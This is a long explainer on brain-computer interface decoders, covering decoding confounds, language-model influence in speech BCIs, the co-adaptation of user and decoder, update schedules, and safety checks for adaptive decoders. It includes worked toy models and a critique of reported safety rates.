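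The same mistake is easy to make when calibrating a BCI. If the software prompts 20 movements to the left and then 20 to the right, a decoder can learn to tell early trials from late ones instead of left from right. Ravishankar and colleagues found signs of this in two handwriting datasets, where decoders confused each letter with the ones recorded just before and after it rather than with similarly shaped letters.

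Random order doesn't help if the test repeats the training material. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people each saw the same 72 images 72 times. The task was to decode which of six categories an image belonged to, but a network could do well by recognising individual images. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 appear to have tested on images already used in training. This inflated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%, with the largest gains in the models that scored best. The networks could even "decode" categories made up by grouping images arbitrarily.

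### Keeping the variance and losing the command

Engineers often compress a recording before decoding it, and compression can discard the better feature before training starts. The newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), in *Your BCI can keep 99% of the variance and lose the command*, gives an exact example with two channels:

x₁ = n + s

x₂ = n − s

The command s is +1 or −1. An unrelated fluctuation n, shared by both channels, is +√99 or −√99. All four combinations of s and n are equally likely. The first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, is the sum of the channels, in which s cancels out. The second is their difference, in which n cancels out.

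| What the software keeps | Share of the variance | Accuracy for the command |
|---|---|---|
| The sum, x₁ + x₂ | 99% | 50%, the same as guessing |
| The difference, x₁ − x₂ | 1% | 100% |

An engineer who kept only the first component could rebuild both channels with an error of just 1% of their variance, but the user would have no control. No decoder could fix this, because the information needed for control is gone. In real data, small components are often noise, so always keeping them isn't safe either. The choice of components should depend on how well each version decodes new data.

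Something similar can happen with real electrodes. For a University of Washington thesis, Si Jia Li (2026), in *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, analysed recordings from a monkey that was reaching for eight targets. Some electrodes inside the cortex were "hubs", whose activity closely matched the signals across the brain's surface. They identified the target only about 26% of the time. Three randomly chosen electrodes from outside this group did better, and larger sets reached about 70%. The hubs probably recorded activity common to the whole area, which says little about any one movement. (*BCI, Decoded* also describes an experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues in which the smaller components came to predict two monkeys' targets better than the larger ones as the animals learned to use an adaptive decoder.)

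### When the language model does the work

In a speech BCI, a language model can make up for weak neural evidence so well that nobody notices the evidence is weak. The system compares candidate sentences by multiplying two sets of odds, one from the brain activity and one from the language model.

Suppose the user is trying to say "Call my daughter", and the closest alternative is "Call my doctor". The language model assigns "doctor" four times the probability of "daughter".

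| Neural odds for "daughter" | Language model's odds | Combined odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 12.5 to 1 | Call my daughter |
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | Call my doctor |
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Call my doctor |

The output is fluent in every row. If the user had meant "doctor", the output could have been correct even with no information from the brain. Someone who mostly says predictable things may therefore see few errors while the neural signal fades, and then find that the system can't produce an unusual sentence when they need one.

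The software can record the two contributions separately on a logarithmic scale, where they add instead of multiplying. In the first row, the brain activity contributes 5.6 bits in favour of "daughter" and the language model 2 bits against. In the second row, the neural contribution has dropped to 1 bit. A steady fall in the neural contribution over several weeks would be a warning even if the word error rate hadn't changed. The measure depends on the accuracy of the network's probabilities, though, and an overconfident network will make the neural evidence look stronger than it is.

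Researchers can check this by removing one source of information at a time. Decoding without the language model shows how many speech sounds the network gets right by itself. Giving the system brain activity from a different sentence shows how many words it gets right from the language model alone. Researchers can also use prompts made of unrelated words, which the language model can't predict well.

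### How updates lock a feature in

Adaptation should let a decoder drop a feature that has stopped working, but whether it does depends on the labels. Suppose the decoder in the eye-movement example retrains on its own output. The labels are then exactly (1/6) × neural feature + (4/6) × eye feature, so least squares returns the same weights, 1/6 and 4/6, even if the eyes stopped following the user's intention weeks ago. Labels from completed selections could reveal the problem because they include the user's corrections.

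Feature selection can make the mistake harder to reverse. Newer implants record from thousands of channels, and processing them all takes power, so software may keep only the most useful ones. Suppose it drops every feature with a weight below 0.2. It would then drop the neural feature, which has a weight of 0.17, and keep the eye feature. When the eyes stop following the intention, the decoder has no other feature to use. If the software no longer estimates a weight for the neural feature, later updates can't restore it.

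Online feature selection chooses the features again while the decoder is in use. Si Jia Li's thesis tested several ways of doing this in a simulation of cursor control with 128 neurons, of which the decoder used 64. Every 10 seconds, the software chose the neurons again and updated the weights. The first method used Lasso, a standard form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero.

Lasso did badly when the software chose the neurons first and then updated only their weights. Many neurons carried similar information, so small amounts of noise changed the selection from one update to the next. When a neuron was selected again after a few rounds, its weight was out of date, and the simulated user reached fewer targets. When the software updated all 128 weights before choosing, performance was about as good as with a perfect selection of neurons. But updating every weight takes more computing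 as the number of channels grows.

The thesis proposes a compromise that rewards the software for keeping its previous selection. It chooses θ, a list with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, to minimise

−log det(CᵀQ⁻¹ΘC) − μ(θ · θ₋₁)

C describes how each feature responds to movement, Q describes the noise, and Θ is a matrix with θ along its diagonal. The first term gets smaller as the chosen features carry more information about the movement. The second gets smaller as the selection overlaps more with the previous selection, θ₋₁, and μ sets how much weight this overlap gets.

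A moderate μ gave the simulated user better control than no reward, without updating every weight. When μ was too high, the software tended to keep its first selection, which was random. The right value is hard to know in advance. Performance peaked at about 0.25 in the simulation, but at 0.008 on recordings with 1,180 features from the surface of a monkey's brain. On those recordings, the compromise predicted the next two minutes of cursor movement better than Lasso with partial updates, and about as well as Lasso with full updates.

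No animal or person used the decoder live in these tests, and every update used the intended movement as its label. The tests therefore don't show whether a good feature would return if the labels came from a decoder that had already dropped it.

### Testing what a decoder uses

The most direct way to test how much a decoder depends on a feature is to remove it. In the eye-movement example, setting the eye feature to zero lowers R² from 0.83 to 0.28. Retraining on the neural feature alone raises R² to 0.50, which is the performance the user could have without the eye feature. The result is less clear in real scalp recordings because eye signals spread to many electrodes. Removing the electrodes nearest the eyes leaves weaker eye signals in the others and also removes some brain activity.

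Researchers can also do the reverse and train a decoder on artefacts alone, as Ravishankar and colleagues did with horizontal eye movement. A high score means that the artefact is sufficient for the task, but it doesn't prove that the original decoder used it. The failure on the letter L in another box was therefore useful extra evidence. A low score is reassuring only about the artefacts that the researchers recorded.

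Testing a decoder on other days and in other situations can expose a false relation without anyone having to guess what it is. But a new day isn't enough if it repeats the old conditions. Ahmed and colleagues warn that accuracy can stay inflated across sessions if both present the images in the same order. A user who always looks at the target will also do so tomorrow. The new test has to break the false relation, for example by asking the user to keep their eyes on a fixed point while moving the cursor. Even then, a drop in performance may have another cause, since ordinary drift also makes decoders worse from day to day.

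Saliency maps show which electrodes and moments most affected a network's answer, but they don't separate brain activity from muscle activity. An electrode over motor cortex can pick up both, so a map centred there can look convincing even if the decoder relies on muscle activity. Li and colleagues note that researchers had already produced saliency maps from the block-design data. Averaging can also hide problems. Ravishankar and colleagues made a map from the average of 120 recordings of the letter L, after checking that the decoder classified the average correctly. Such a map describes a much cleaner signal than a user would produce in a single attempt.

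Timing sometimes gives better evidence of where a signal comes from. *Decoding Saccadic Eye Movements from Brain Signals Using an Endovascular Neural Interface* (2025) describes a decoder of eye movements that uses electrodes inside a blood vessel. Part of the signal came before the eyes moved, so the electrical effect of the movement can't have produced that part. This argument depends on measuring the start of the movement accurately. Early timing also wouldn't rule out a suboptimal feature in a cursor decoder, because brain activity that prepares an eye movement corresponds to that movement rather than to the intended cursor movement.

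### When an eye movement is a useful input

Signals from the eyes or muscles are useful to some users. In the example, such a signal raised R² from 0.50 to 0.83 while the user looked at the targets. *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery* (2025) suggests that interfaces could use blinks when good EEG isn't available, and Si Jia Li's thesis notes that BCIs increasingly combine brain signals with muscle recordings. T15 already uses an eye tracker to rate his sentences.

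T15 knows what the eye tracker does, but the user of a decoder that has picked up eye movements by accident doesn't know it relies on them, and someone with ALS may lose control of the muscles involved. If engineers declare the signal as an input, they can measure it with its own sensor, report how well the decoder works without it, and keep a version that uses brain activity alone. In the example, software that detected the user reading a caption could switch to that version, giving an R² of 0.50 instead of −0.28.

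## What happens when the user and the decoder learn at the same time?

People learn to use a decoder much as they learn to use a tool. After a few hours with an unfamiliar computer mouse, they can move it correctly without much thought. If someone changes the mouse's sensitivity overnight, some of what they learned no longer works. A decoder update can have the same effect, even if the new decoder is better.

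The earlier step-size calculation assumed that the user's brain signals drifted without responding to the decoder. In co-adaptation, the user and the decoder learn at the same time, and each changes the problem the other has to solve.

### How users learn a decoder

*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* divides the user's task into two parts. The brain has to produce consistent activity in the features the decoder uses and learn how each pattern of activity moves the device.

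Some of this learning is fast. If researchers rotate a decoder's output, so that activity for "up" moves the cursor to the upper right, the brain can compensate within tens to hundreds of attempts. It does so mostly by re-aiming, that is, using the existing pattern for "upper left" to move up. When the researchers remove the rotation, the cursor veers in the opposite direction for a while. *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation* describes a recent experiment of this kind, in which two macaques faced rotations of 50 or 90 degrees.

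Other changes take days. If two neurons normally rise and fall together and the decoder requires one to rise while the other falls, the brain has to produce a new pattern, because re-aiming isn't enough. Over several days, the neurons that drive the decoder also start to behave differently from their immediate neighbours. This learning requires the brain to work out which neurons caused an error, which researchers call credit assignment. Part of the process may depend on sleep. It also involves regions the decoder doesn't record from. Blocking plasticity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, can prevent animals from learning a decoder that uses motor cortex.

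The clearest evidence that users can learn a decoder comes from monkeys that used the same one for weeks. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, researchers trained a linear decoder once on 10 to 15 neurons and then kept it fixed. The neurons' activity changed at first, then settled into a pattern that gave accurate control. The monkeys also learned decoders whose weights the researchers had randomly shuffled among the neurons. The learned pattern was easy to recall and resisted interference, like an ordinary motor skill.

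But using a BCI doesn't always change the brain activity that controls it. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* describes a participant, NS, whose BCI identified which finger she was trying to move. The activity for each finger hardly changed over weeks of use. She knew which fingers the decoder confused, but their activity patterns didn't become more distinct. However, she saw the result only after each attempt, and nobody altered the decoder to make her adapt. Continuous feedback might have given her more to learn from.

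### Two learners correcting one error

A model with two numbers shows what can happen when both sides correct the same error. The user wants the cursor to move at speed 1 and produces a brain signal of strength u. The decoder multiplies that signal by d, so the cursor's speed is ud and the error is

e = 1 − ud

Suppose each side tries to make e²/2 as small as possible and follows its own gradient, the direction in which a small change reduces the error fastest. The updates are

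u ← u + a d e

d ← d + b u e

Here a is the user's learning rate and b is the decoder's. Multiplying the new u by the new d gives the new error. If the old error was small, the new one is approximately

(1 − a d² − b u²) e

When u and d are both close to 1, each round of learning therefore multiplies the error by 1 − a − b.

With a learning rate of 1.2, either the user or the decoder can learn safely alone. Each update overshoots slightly, so the error changes sign but shrinks to a fifth of its size. If both learn at 1.2, the error is multiplied by 1 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −1.4, so it grows. The table starts from u = 0.9 and d = 1 and uses the exact updates.

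| Round | Error if only the user learns | Error if both learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.0008 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |

Each side makes a reasonable correction for the error it sees, but neither allows for the other's correction.

In this model, the error settles into an alternation instead of growing forever, with the cursor moving at about 53% of the intended speed in one round and 130% in the next. If both rates are above about 1.3, the pattern may never repeat, and a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different sequence of errors. *Myoelectric co-adaptation* proposes that this kind of chaos explains why control through muscle signals sometimes comes and goes, and describes a 10-day experiment to look for it.

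The simpler of two ways to keep the error from growing is to learn more slowly. Near u = d = 1, the two rates must add up to less than 2, so if the user learns at 1.2, the decoder's rate must stay below 0.8. An engineer can set only the decoder's rate, and users learn at different speeds.

The other way is for the user and decoder to take turns. If the user adjusts first and the decoder then responds to the remaining error, each step multiplies the error by −0.2, leaving 4% of its original size. Learning rates that fail when both adapt at once therefore work well when they alternate. This is a reason to keep a decoder fixed for a while between updates, even if the software could update it continuously.

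The model shows that engineers can't tell whether an update rule is stable by testing it on stored recordings, because the recorded user doesn't respond to the decoder. The value of 2 is not a safety limit for any actual BCI, since real users don't adjust a single number by calculating a gradient.

### No error, but a poor signal

The model has another problem even when learning is slow and stable. The error is zero whenever ud = 1, which is true for infinitely many pairs of u and d. These include a strong brain signal with a decoder gain of 1 and a weak signal that the decoder amplifies four times.

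These solutions differ when the recording contains noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 before the decoder multiplies it. The last column gives the factor by which a small error changes each round when both learning rates are 0.4.

| User's signal u | Decoder gain d | Average error | Noise in the cursor's speed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
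| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | −5.4 |

In the last row, the cursor reaches the intended speed on average but jitters badly, especially when the user wants it to stay still. The pair is also unstable. The decoder amplifies the user's signal so much that the user's adjustment overcorrects, changing the speed by 6.4 times the error. The decoder's own adjustment removes only 2.5% of the error.

A helpful decoder can lead the user towards these poorer solutions. Producing a strong, distinct signal probably takes effort. Suppose that whenever the error is zero, the user relaxes and u falls by 1%. The decoder detects the slower cursor and raises its gain to compensate, so the user again sees no error and relaxes a little more. After 69 updates, the signal has halved and the gain has doubled, while the average speed has stayed correct.

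To stop this, the designer can give each side a cost for something other than the error. The user's cost becomes e²/2 + λu²/2, where λ sets the cost of effort. The decoder's cost becomes e²/2 + μd²/2, where μ discourages a high gain. The two sides stop changing when neither can lower its own cost by acting alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Setting both gradients to zero gives

u/d = √(μ/λ)

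e = √(λμ)

With λ fixed at 0.01, the designer's choice of μ determines how the work is shared.

| Decoder penalty μ | User's signal u | Decoder gain d | Remaining error | Noise in the cursor's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.0025 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

The decoder in the bottom row has the smallest average error but also the noisiest cursor, so a designer who looked only at average error would choose it.

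### From the toy model to formal theory

Early formal work on co-adaptation focused mostly on the decoder. In *Closed-loop decoder adaptation algorithms for brain-machine interface systems*, Dangi starts from the usual procedure of fitting a decoder to brain activity recorded while someone makes, watches or imagines movements. Closed-loop decoder adaptation then refits the decoder while the person is using it.

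Engineers use convergence analysis to work out whether those updates will settle on a good decoder and how quickly. A common precaution is to move only part of the way towards each new estimate. If the user's brain activity stays the same and the estimates are right on average, moving a tenth of the way each time leaves about 35% of the original error after ten updates. Engineers also have to decide how often to update the decoder and which parameters to keep fixed. They can learn a lot about the algorithm from these calculations, but the decoder it should settle on keeps changing as the user learns.

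Later models include the user as a second learner. In one, the brain learns to encode an intention while the decoder learns to read it, and both adapt to minimise control errors and effort. Simulations of this kind reproduce the improvement seen in closed-loop experiments. They also suggest that a decoder can perform better if its update rule accounts for the user's continued learning. In other simulations, mild learning rates let the pair settle, in line with the two-number model.

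In *A Game-Theoretic Model for Co-Adaptive BMI*, Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2022) treat the user and the decoder as players in a game. In each trial, the user sees a target and produces firing rates, which the decoder turns into a cursor position. Both then learn from the squared distance between cursor and target before the next trial. If both follow gradients, whether they reach an equilibrium depends on their learning rates.

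This game belongs to a convenient class called potential games. In a potential game, a single function falls whenever either player lowers its own cost. In the two-number example, that function is

e²/2 + λu²/2 + μd²/2

Researchers can therefore find equilibria by looking for the points where one function is flat, instead of following both learners through every possible history. But the method requires them to know what the user's brain is trying to minimise, which they have to guess, whereas they can write down the decoder's cost function exactly.

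Experimental tests so far have mostly used muscle signals. *Co-Adaptive Myoelectric Interface for Continuous Control* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, 2022) tested the game-theoretic approach with an interface that reads muscles' electrical activity. In related experiments, people used forearm contractions to keep a cursor on a moving target while the decoder adapted. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes the aim as a principled way to design interfaces that adapt to their users.

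Muscle signals are a sensible place to start because researchers can recruit many able-bodied people and repeat the experiment with different learning rates. But these people already know how to use their forearms, and their muscles give a stronger and steadier signal than an implanted array does. The results support the theory of two learners in general, but don't show which learning rates would be safe for someone with a brain implant.

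### What adaptation may do to the brain's signals

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in September 2026, Rajeswaran and colleagues looked for lasting effects of adaptation in the brain. They analysed recordings from two macaques that learned to control a cursor over ten series of training sessions. The decoder adapted from time to time during each series.

As the animals learned, information about their targets became concentrated in fewer neurons. *BCI, Decoded* also reports that, late in training, the lower-variance half of the principal components predicted the target better than the higher-variance half.

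Rajeswaran and colleagues also used a computational model to study how the decoder's help might shape what the brain learns. One plausible explanation is that an adaptive decoder corrects many errors before the brain has to. The remaining errors would then affect only some neurons, and the brain would keep improving those while the others contributed less.

The evidence that adaptation caused the concentration is weaker than the evidence that the concentration occurred. The recordings with fixed decoders came from other monkeys using a different kind of decoder. Nobody randomly assigned fixed and adaptive decoders to the same animals, and a model can't replace that comparison, though it can show that an explanation is possible. Control analyses of the movement period and of ordinary arm movements supported the researchers' interpretation, but *BCI, Decoded* points out that they didn't rule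 out every alternative.

If the effect is real, it could make a BCI more fragile. Suppose ten neurons have independent noise, and each neuron's strength is its signal variance divided by its noise variance. If S is the sum of the strengths, the best linear decoder has an R² of S/(1 + S). In both cases below, S starts at 5.

| Neurons lost | Information spread evenly over ten neurons | Most information in two neurons |
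|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The strongest one | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| The two strongest | 0.80 | 0.33 |

In the concentrated case, the two strong neurons each have a strength of 2.25, and the other eight each have 0.0625. The scores are those after engineers refit the decoder, so recalibration can't make up the difference.

Concentration could also have advantages. If neurons drop out at random, the first loss has an 80% chance of affecting one of the eight weak ones, which would hardly matter. A decoder that needs only a few neurons also takes less computing power. Whether the BCI becomes more or less robust depends on which electrodes fail. The monkey study analysed stored data and did not test how the animals would cope with such losses.

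The low-variance patterns also pose a problem for monitoring. MINDFUL, the drift measure from the third section, summarises neural activity by its five largest components. If the command is carried by smaller components, those five numbers could stay steady while the useful signal changes. MINDFUL's other four numbers describe the decoder's output and might still reveal the change. The monkey study didn't test whether a decoder would work better in live use without the high-variance components, so it doesn't justify removing them.

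### Does frequent updating get in the way of learning?

Researchers disagree about how much a decoder should change while someone is learning to use it. *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm* (Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arguments on both sides.

One objection to frequent updates is that the same brain activity can move the cursor differently from one hour to the next, so the user has no consistent rule to learn. Another is that the decoder may make the task so easy that the user sees few errors and has little reason to produce a clearer signal, as with the relaxing user in the two-number model.

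Updating the decoder can help the user learn, because a decoder that works gives more meaningful feedback. A beginner whose cursor moves almost at random can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, and may give up. Updates can also remove the effects of drift, which would otherwise keep changing what the user has to learn.

Frequent recalibration also makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the user or the decoder. Suppose that on the first day the user's signal is 0.5 and the decoder's gain is 1, so the cursor moves at half the intended speed. Ten days later, the signal is 0.4 and the gain is 2, so the cursor moves at 80% of the intended speed. The learning curve rises even though the user's signal has become weaker. Researchers can detect this by measuring the brain activity directly, for example by testing how well the features for different commands separate, or by bringing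 back an old decoder for a few minutes. Results from the old decoder are harder to interpret, because a failure could mean either that the signals have drifted or that the user has learned the new decoder.

The critics generally still want engineers to update decoders. They propose adapting the decoder at the start of a session, until it has recovered from overnight changes, and then keeping it fixed or nearly fixed while the user practises.

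Cunha and colleagues tested part of this schedule with EEG. Twenty able-bodied beginners played a game in which they imagined squeezing a lemon to make a hammer hit a cartoon ghost. After ten calibration trials, the software retrained the classifier every ten trials, using at most the latest 80 trials. It did so for three runs (about 30 minutes), then kept the classifier fixed for two more runs (about 20 minutes).

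Stopping the updates had no significant effect on accuracy, the users' learning or the stability of their brain signals. Fifteen of the 20 people did better than chance. But everyone had the adaptive runs first, and no comparison group continued with updates, so practice and tiredness could have hidden a difference. Twenty minutes is also too short to show whether a fixed decoder helps people develop a lasting skill. The result mainly shows that a system can stop adapting after half an hour without an obvious loss of control.

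### Learning while the decoder adapts

Orsborn and colleagues (2014) tested whether monkeys could develop a lasting skill with a decoder that sometimes changed. According to *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control*, earlier work had found that regularly training a new decoder prevented the brain from forming a stable pattern, even when the decoder used the same neurons. This gave some reason to doubt that the monkeys could develop such a skill.

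Orsborn and colleagues adapted the decoder first to make it usable and later to compensate for changes in the recorded neurons. These adaptations were small and infrequent, and the decoder stayed fixed for long periods between them. The monkeys' control improved beyond what the initial adaptation had given them. They retained the skill, and it became more resistant to interference from the brain networks that control natural movement.

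This is good evidence that some adaptation is compatible with learning, but much weaker evidence that continuous adaptation is, because the animals had plenty of time to practise with each version of the decoder.

Silversmith and colleagues (2021) tested an adaptive decoder in one person with paralysis, who controlled a cursor through a 128-channel ECoG implant. The decoder adapted in both conditions, but the researchers either carried its weights over from session to session or reset them every day. According to the abstract, which Inverse reprinted, carrying the weights over led to a stable neural map and "plug-and-play" control. Daily resets made performance worse, and the amount the person relearned varied. Once the map was stable, the researchers could also add new controls.

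The two-number model suggests why restarting could be harmful. Suppose a user has learned to produce a signal of 0.8 with a gain of 1.25, so the cursor moves at the right speed. The next morning, the software resets the gain to 1. The cursor now moves at 0.8 of the intended speed, and the user has to adjust again, although the old pair worked. A real decoder has hundreds of weights, so a restart can change the role of every channel.

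The participant's ECoG signals were stable, which made it easier to keep the old weights. Freeman (2020) emphasises both this stability and the machine learning in *Stable recordings enable ‘plug-and-play’ control of brain–computer interface*. The electrodes in an intracortical array may record different neurons after a few days, so some of the old weights no longer correspond to anything the user has learned.

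### Which update schedule fits which user?

The experiments disagree less than the arguments about them, because each tested a different schedule.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared or tested | Schedule it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map*, monkeys | One decoder, unchanged for weeks | Leave the decoder alone while the same neurons remain available |
| Orsborn and colleagues, monkeys | Occasional adaptation with long fixed periods | Update to fix a poor start or a changed recording |
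| Silversmith and colleagues, one person with ECoG | Weights carried over or reset daily | Continue from the previous decoder instead of starting again |
| Cunha and colleagues, 20 people with EEG | Half an hour of adaptation, then a fixed classifier | Stop adapting once control is adequate, at least within a session |

None of these experiments supports replacing a working decoder with an unrelated one every day, and none shows the best interval between updates. A fixed decoder helps the user learn only while its input signals remain stable, and T5's recordings changed so much within two weeks that his old decoder no longer worked well on its own.

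The best schedule may also depend on what the user has to learn. Someone using a shuffled cursor decoder must learn a new skill, so a consistent rule should matter a great deal. T15's speech decoder uses his attempts to make movements he practised all his life. It recalibrates after every few sentences, and he has used it successfully for 19 months. He probably has less to learn, so frequent updates may disrupt him less. However, he did change how he attempted to speak, and Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that the timing and accuracy of feedback can alter speech-related brain activity even when the task stays the same.

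A direct test would give each participant different decoder update schedules in random order, each lasting long enough for a skill to develop. Researchers would have to measure the user's brain signals as well as the cursor's accuracy. The study would take months for each participant, and the skill learned under one schedule could carry over into the next.

<!-- Note to the editor: the S3 thesis is not used. The researcher's note leaves its use to your decision, because the journal page was refused with an instruction not to seek the study elsewhere, and no decision was recorded. The Rajeswaran passage therefore rests on S5 and your outline and is shorter than you asked for. Merel et al., Müller et al. and Perdikis and Millán are unnamed because their pages are marked background only. -->

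## What must an adaptive decoder guarantee to be safe?

An engineer can guarantee what the system does when the decoder gets the user's intention wrong and what must happen before an update changes the decoder, but cannot guarantee that the decoder will always be right. How strict these guarantees need to be depends on what the decoder controls.

### What a wrong command can do

| Output | Typical error | Can the user take it back? | What should happen when the software stops |
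|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A click on the wrong button | Usually, unless the click sends, pays or deletes something | The cursor stays where it is |
| Speech | A synthetic voice speaks a sentence the user didn't intend | The user can correct it, but the listener has already heard it | Silence, with another way to call for help |
| Robotic arm, wheelchair or stimulated limb | A movement at the wrong time or in the wrong direction | Not after a collision or a fall | It depends on the moment: a wheelchair should brake, but a hand holding a hot drink should keep its grip |
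| Brain stimulation | Pulses that are too strong or too weak | The setting can go back, but side effects may take longer to fade | A fixed level that a clinician has already tested |

Stopping is therefore not always safe. Someone who depends on a speech BCI can't call for help once it goes silent.

Speech also has a problem of attribution that the other outputs mostly lack. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the question of "who said what" when a language model helps choose the words. A listener who hears an offensive sentence cannot tell whether it came from the user, a decoding error or the language model. Showing important sentences to the user before the voice speaks them is a sensible precaution, although it slows the conversation.

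### Eight requirements

Most of the human evidence on safeguards comes from T15's home BCI and from adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which an implant adjusts its electrical pulses according to the brain activity around its electrodes. In the table, "in people" means only that somebody has used the safeguard, not that a trial has shown it prevents harm.

| Requirement | How to test it | Evidence so far |
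|---|---|---|
| Outputs stay within fixed limits, and there is a safe idle state | Feed in extreme and missing signals, and check that the output never leaves its limits | Output limits in people, with adaptive DBS |
| The system withholds a command when the evidence for it is weak | Count the wrong commands that get through and the right ones it blocks | Recorded data only |
| The decoder learns only from data that pass a stated check | Insert wrong labels and measure the damage | In people: T15 rates his own sentences |
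| A new decoder must pass a test before it takes over | Submit deliberately damaged decoders | In people: T15's system compares versions on saved sentences |
| The system can go back to the last good version | Force a return during use and time it | Only proposed for learned decoders, though adaptive DBS can return to a fixed setting |
| One update can change the decoder only a little, and all updates together have a limit too | Run months of updates on drifting signals | Step sizes tested in simulation, a limit on total change only proposed |
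| The user has another input that works without the decoder | Switch the decoder off and ask the user to call for help | In people: T15 has an eye tracker |
| The user gets notice of updates and can pause learning | Ask the user to pause it while control is poor | Pausing in people, in part; notice of each update only proposed |

The evidence on pausing is partial because neither system fully meets the requirement. DBS patients can pause adjustments to their treatment, but their device has no decoder that learns. T15's privacy mode stops his decoder from learning from a conversation, though it is meant to keep the conversation private.

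Some of these requirements depend on others. A pause button is useless if the user can't steer the cursor to it, so it has to work through the fallback input. The limits on output should be set outside the decoder, where no update can change them. If the limit on a wheelchair's speed were one of the decoder's weights, a bad update could raise it.

Going back to the last good version is difficult because a decoder is only good for the signals it was tested on. The newest saved version may not be the best one today, since brain activity can return towards an earlier pattern, as T5's did. A safer system would keep several versions, including one from a prompted calibration, and try each briefly before choosing. The user may also have to relearn a version they haven't used for weeks.

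### How many selections does a test need?

Suppose a new cursor decoder picks the wrong target with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n selections without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a new decoder makes no errors in 59 selections, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. A decoder with a 5% error rate would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of making no errors in that many selections.

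| Error rate to rule out | Error-free selections needed | Time at 3 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.5 hours |

(Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers.)

Three minutes of testing a day is tolerable, but not two and a half hours. A daily test can catch a decoder that has clearly deteriorated, but it can't show that dangerous errors are rare. For a wheelchair, that assurance has to come from something else, such as a speed limit or an obstacle sensor.

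The test also rejects many good decoders. A decoder with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 selections. Allowing one mistake would reject fewer good decoders, but the test would then need 93 selections to support the same claim. In the tests by Singer-Clark and colleagues, T15 picked the wrong target 7% of the time. His cursor would have passed the 59-selection test only about once in 70 attempts, yet it was already useful to him. The required error rate should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do.

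Repeating the test creates the opposite problem, because software that keeps testing new candidates until one passes will eventually install a bad decoder. Suppose the software produces a new candidate every day for 30 days, each with an error rate of exactly 5%. Each candidate has only a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 77%.

Drift also weakens the test result, because a test at 9 a.m. is evidence only about the signals at that time. If the error rate is 1% then and rises by one percentage point an hour, it reaches 11% by 7 p.m., even though the morning test was correct.

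Drift also makes errors cluster, so the selections are no longer independent. If a slowly changing baseline makes ten selections in a row succeed or fail together, the 59 selections amount to only about six independent results, and six successes rule out only error rates above 39%. Spreading the test over the day would help, as would a drift monitor that triggers a new test, although such monitors can miss changes in tuning.

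In T15's speech system, each round of updates adds only about two sentences to the test data. That may be enough to reject a broken decoder, but it is far too little to detect a rise in the word error rate from 3% to 4%.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small losses add up. If the test can't detect a loss of half a percentage point, 60 updates could lower performance by 30 points without any of them failing the test. The software should therefore also compare new versions with a frozen reference, on a prompted task with known answers. Because the reference will get worse as the signals drift, new versions should also meet a fixed standard.

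### Withholding a command

A decoder that has passed its test will still receive signals it can't interpret. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes GUARDIAN, a program that checks each command before it reaches an assistive robot. Kim and Parker Jones tested it on stored EEG from nine people who had imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. They treated the imagined movements as commands to grasp, release, move and rotate.

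GUARDIAN first makes the decoder's probabilities more cautious by blending them with an equal chance for all four commands. With half the weight on each, a probability of 90% becomes 57.5%. It then checks three things about the signal:

- The entropy of the blended probabilities must be below 75% of its maximum, so the decoder can't be close to guessing.
- Activity between 20 and 45 Hz, where muscle signals are common, must not be far above the person's normal level.
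- The preferred command must not have changed too often over the last ten steps, which cover a tenth of a second.

The system also checks whether the robot can reach the object, whether the robot is in a safe position, and whether the action makes sense after the previous one. If any check fails, the robot stays idle.

The four decoders in the test performed poorly, identifying between 27% and 46% of the imagined movements correctly, when guessing would give 25%. They were also overconfident. One had an average confidence of 73% but was right only 30% of the time, so checking its confidence alone would have been of little use.

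Kim and Parker Jones report a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%. This is the share of trials in which GUARDIAN stopped a wrong command or allowed a correct one, not the share of trials without harm. For the least accurate decoder, 73% of the commands were wrong, so a program that stopped every command would score 73%.

With the best decoder, GUARDIAN stopped 52% of all commands. If the reported rates all describe the same trials, about 48 commands in every 100 reached the robot, and about four of those were wrong. A robot that carries out only about half of its user's commands might be safe, but few people would want to use it.

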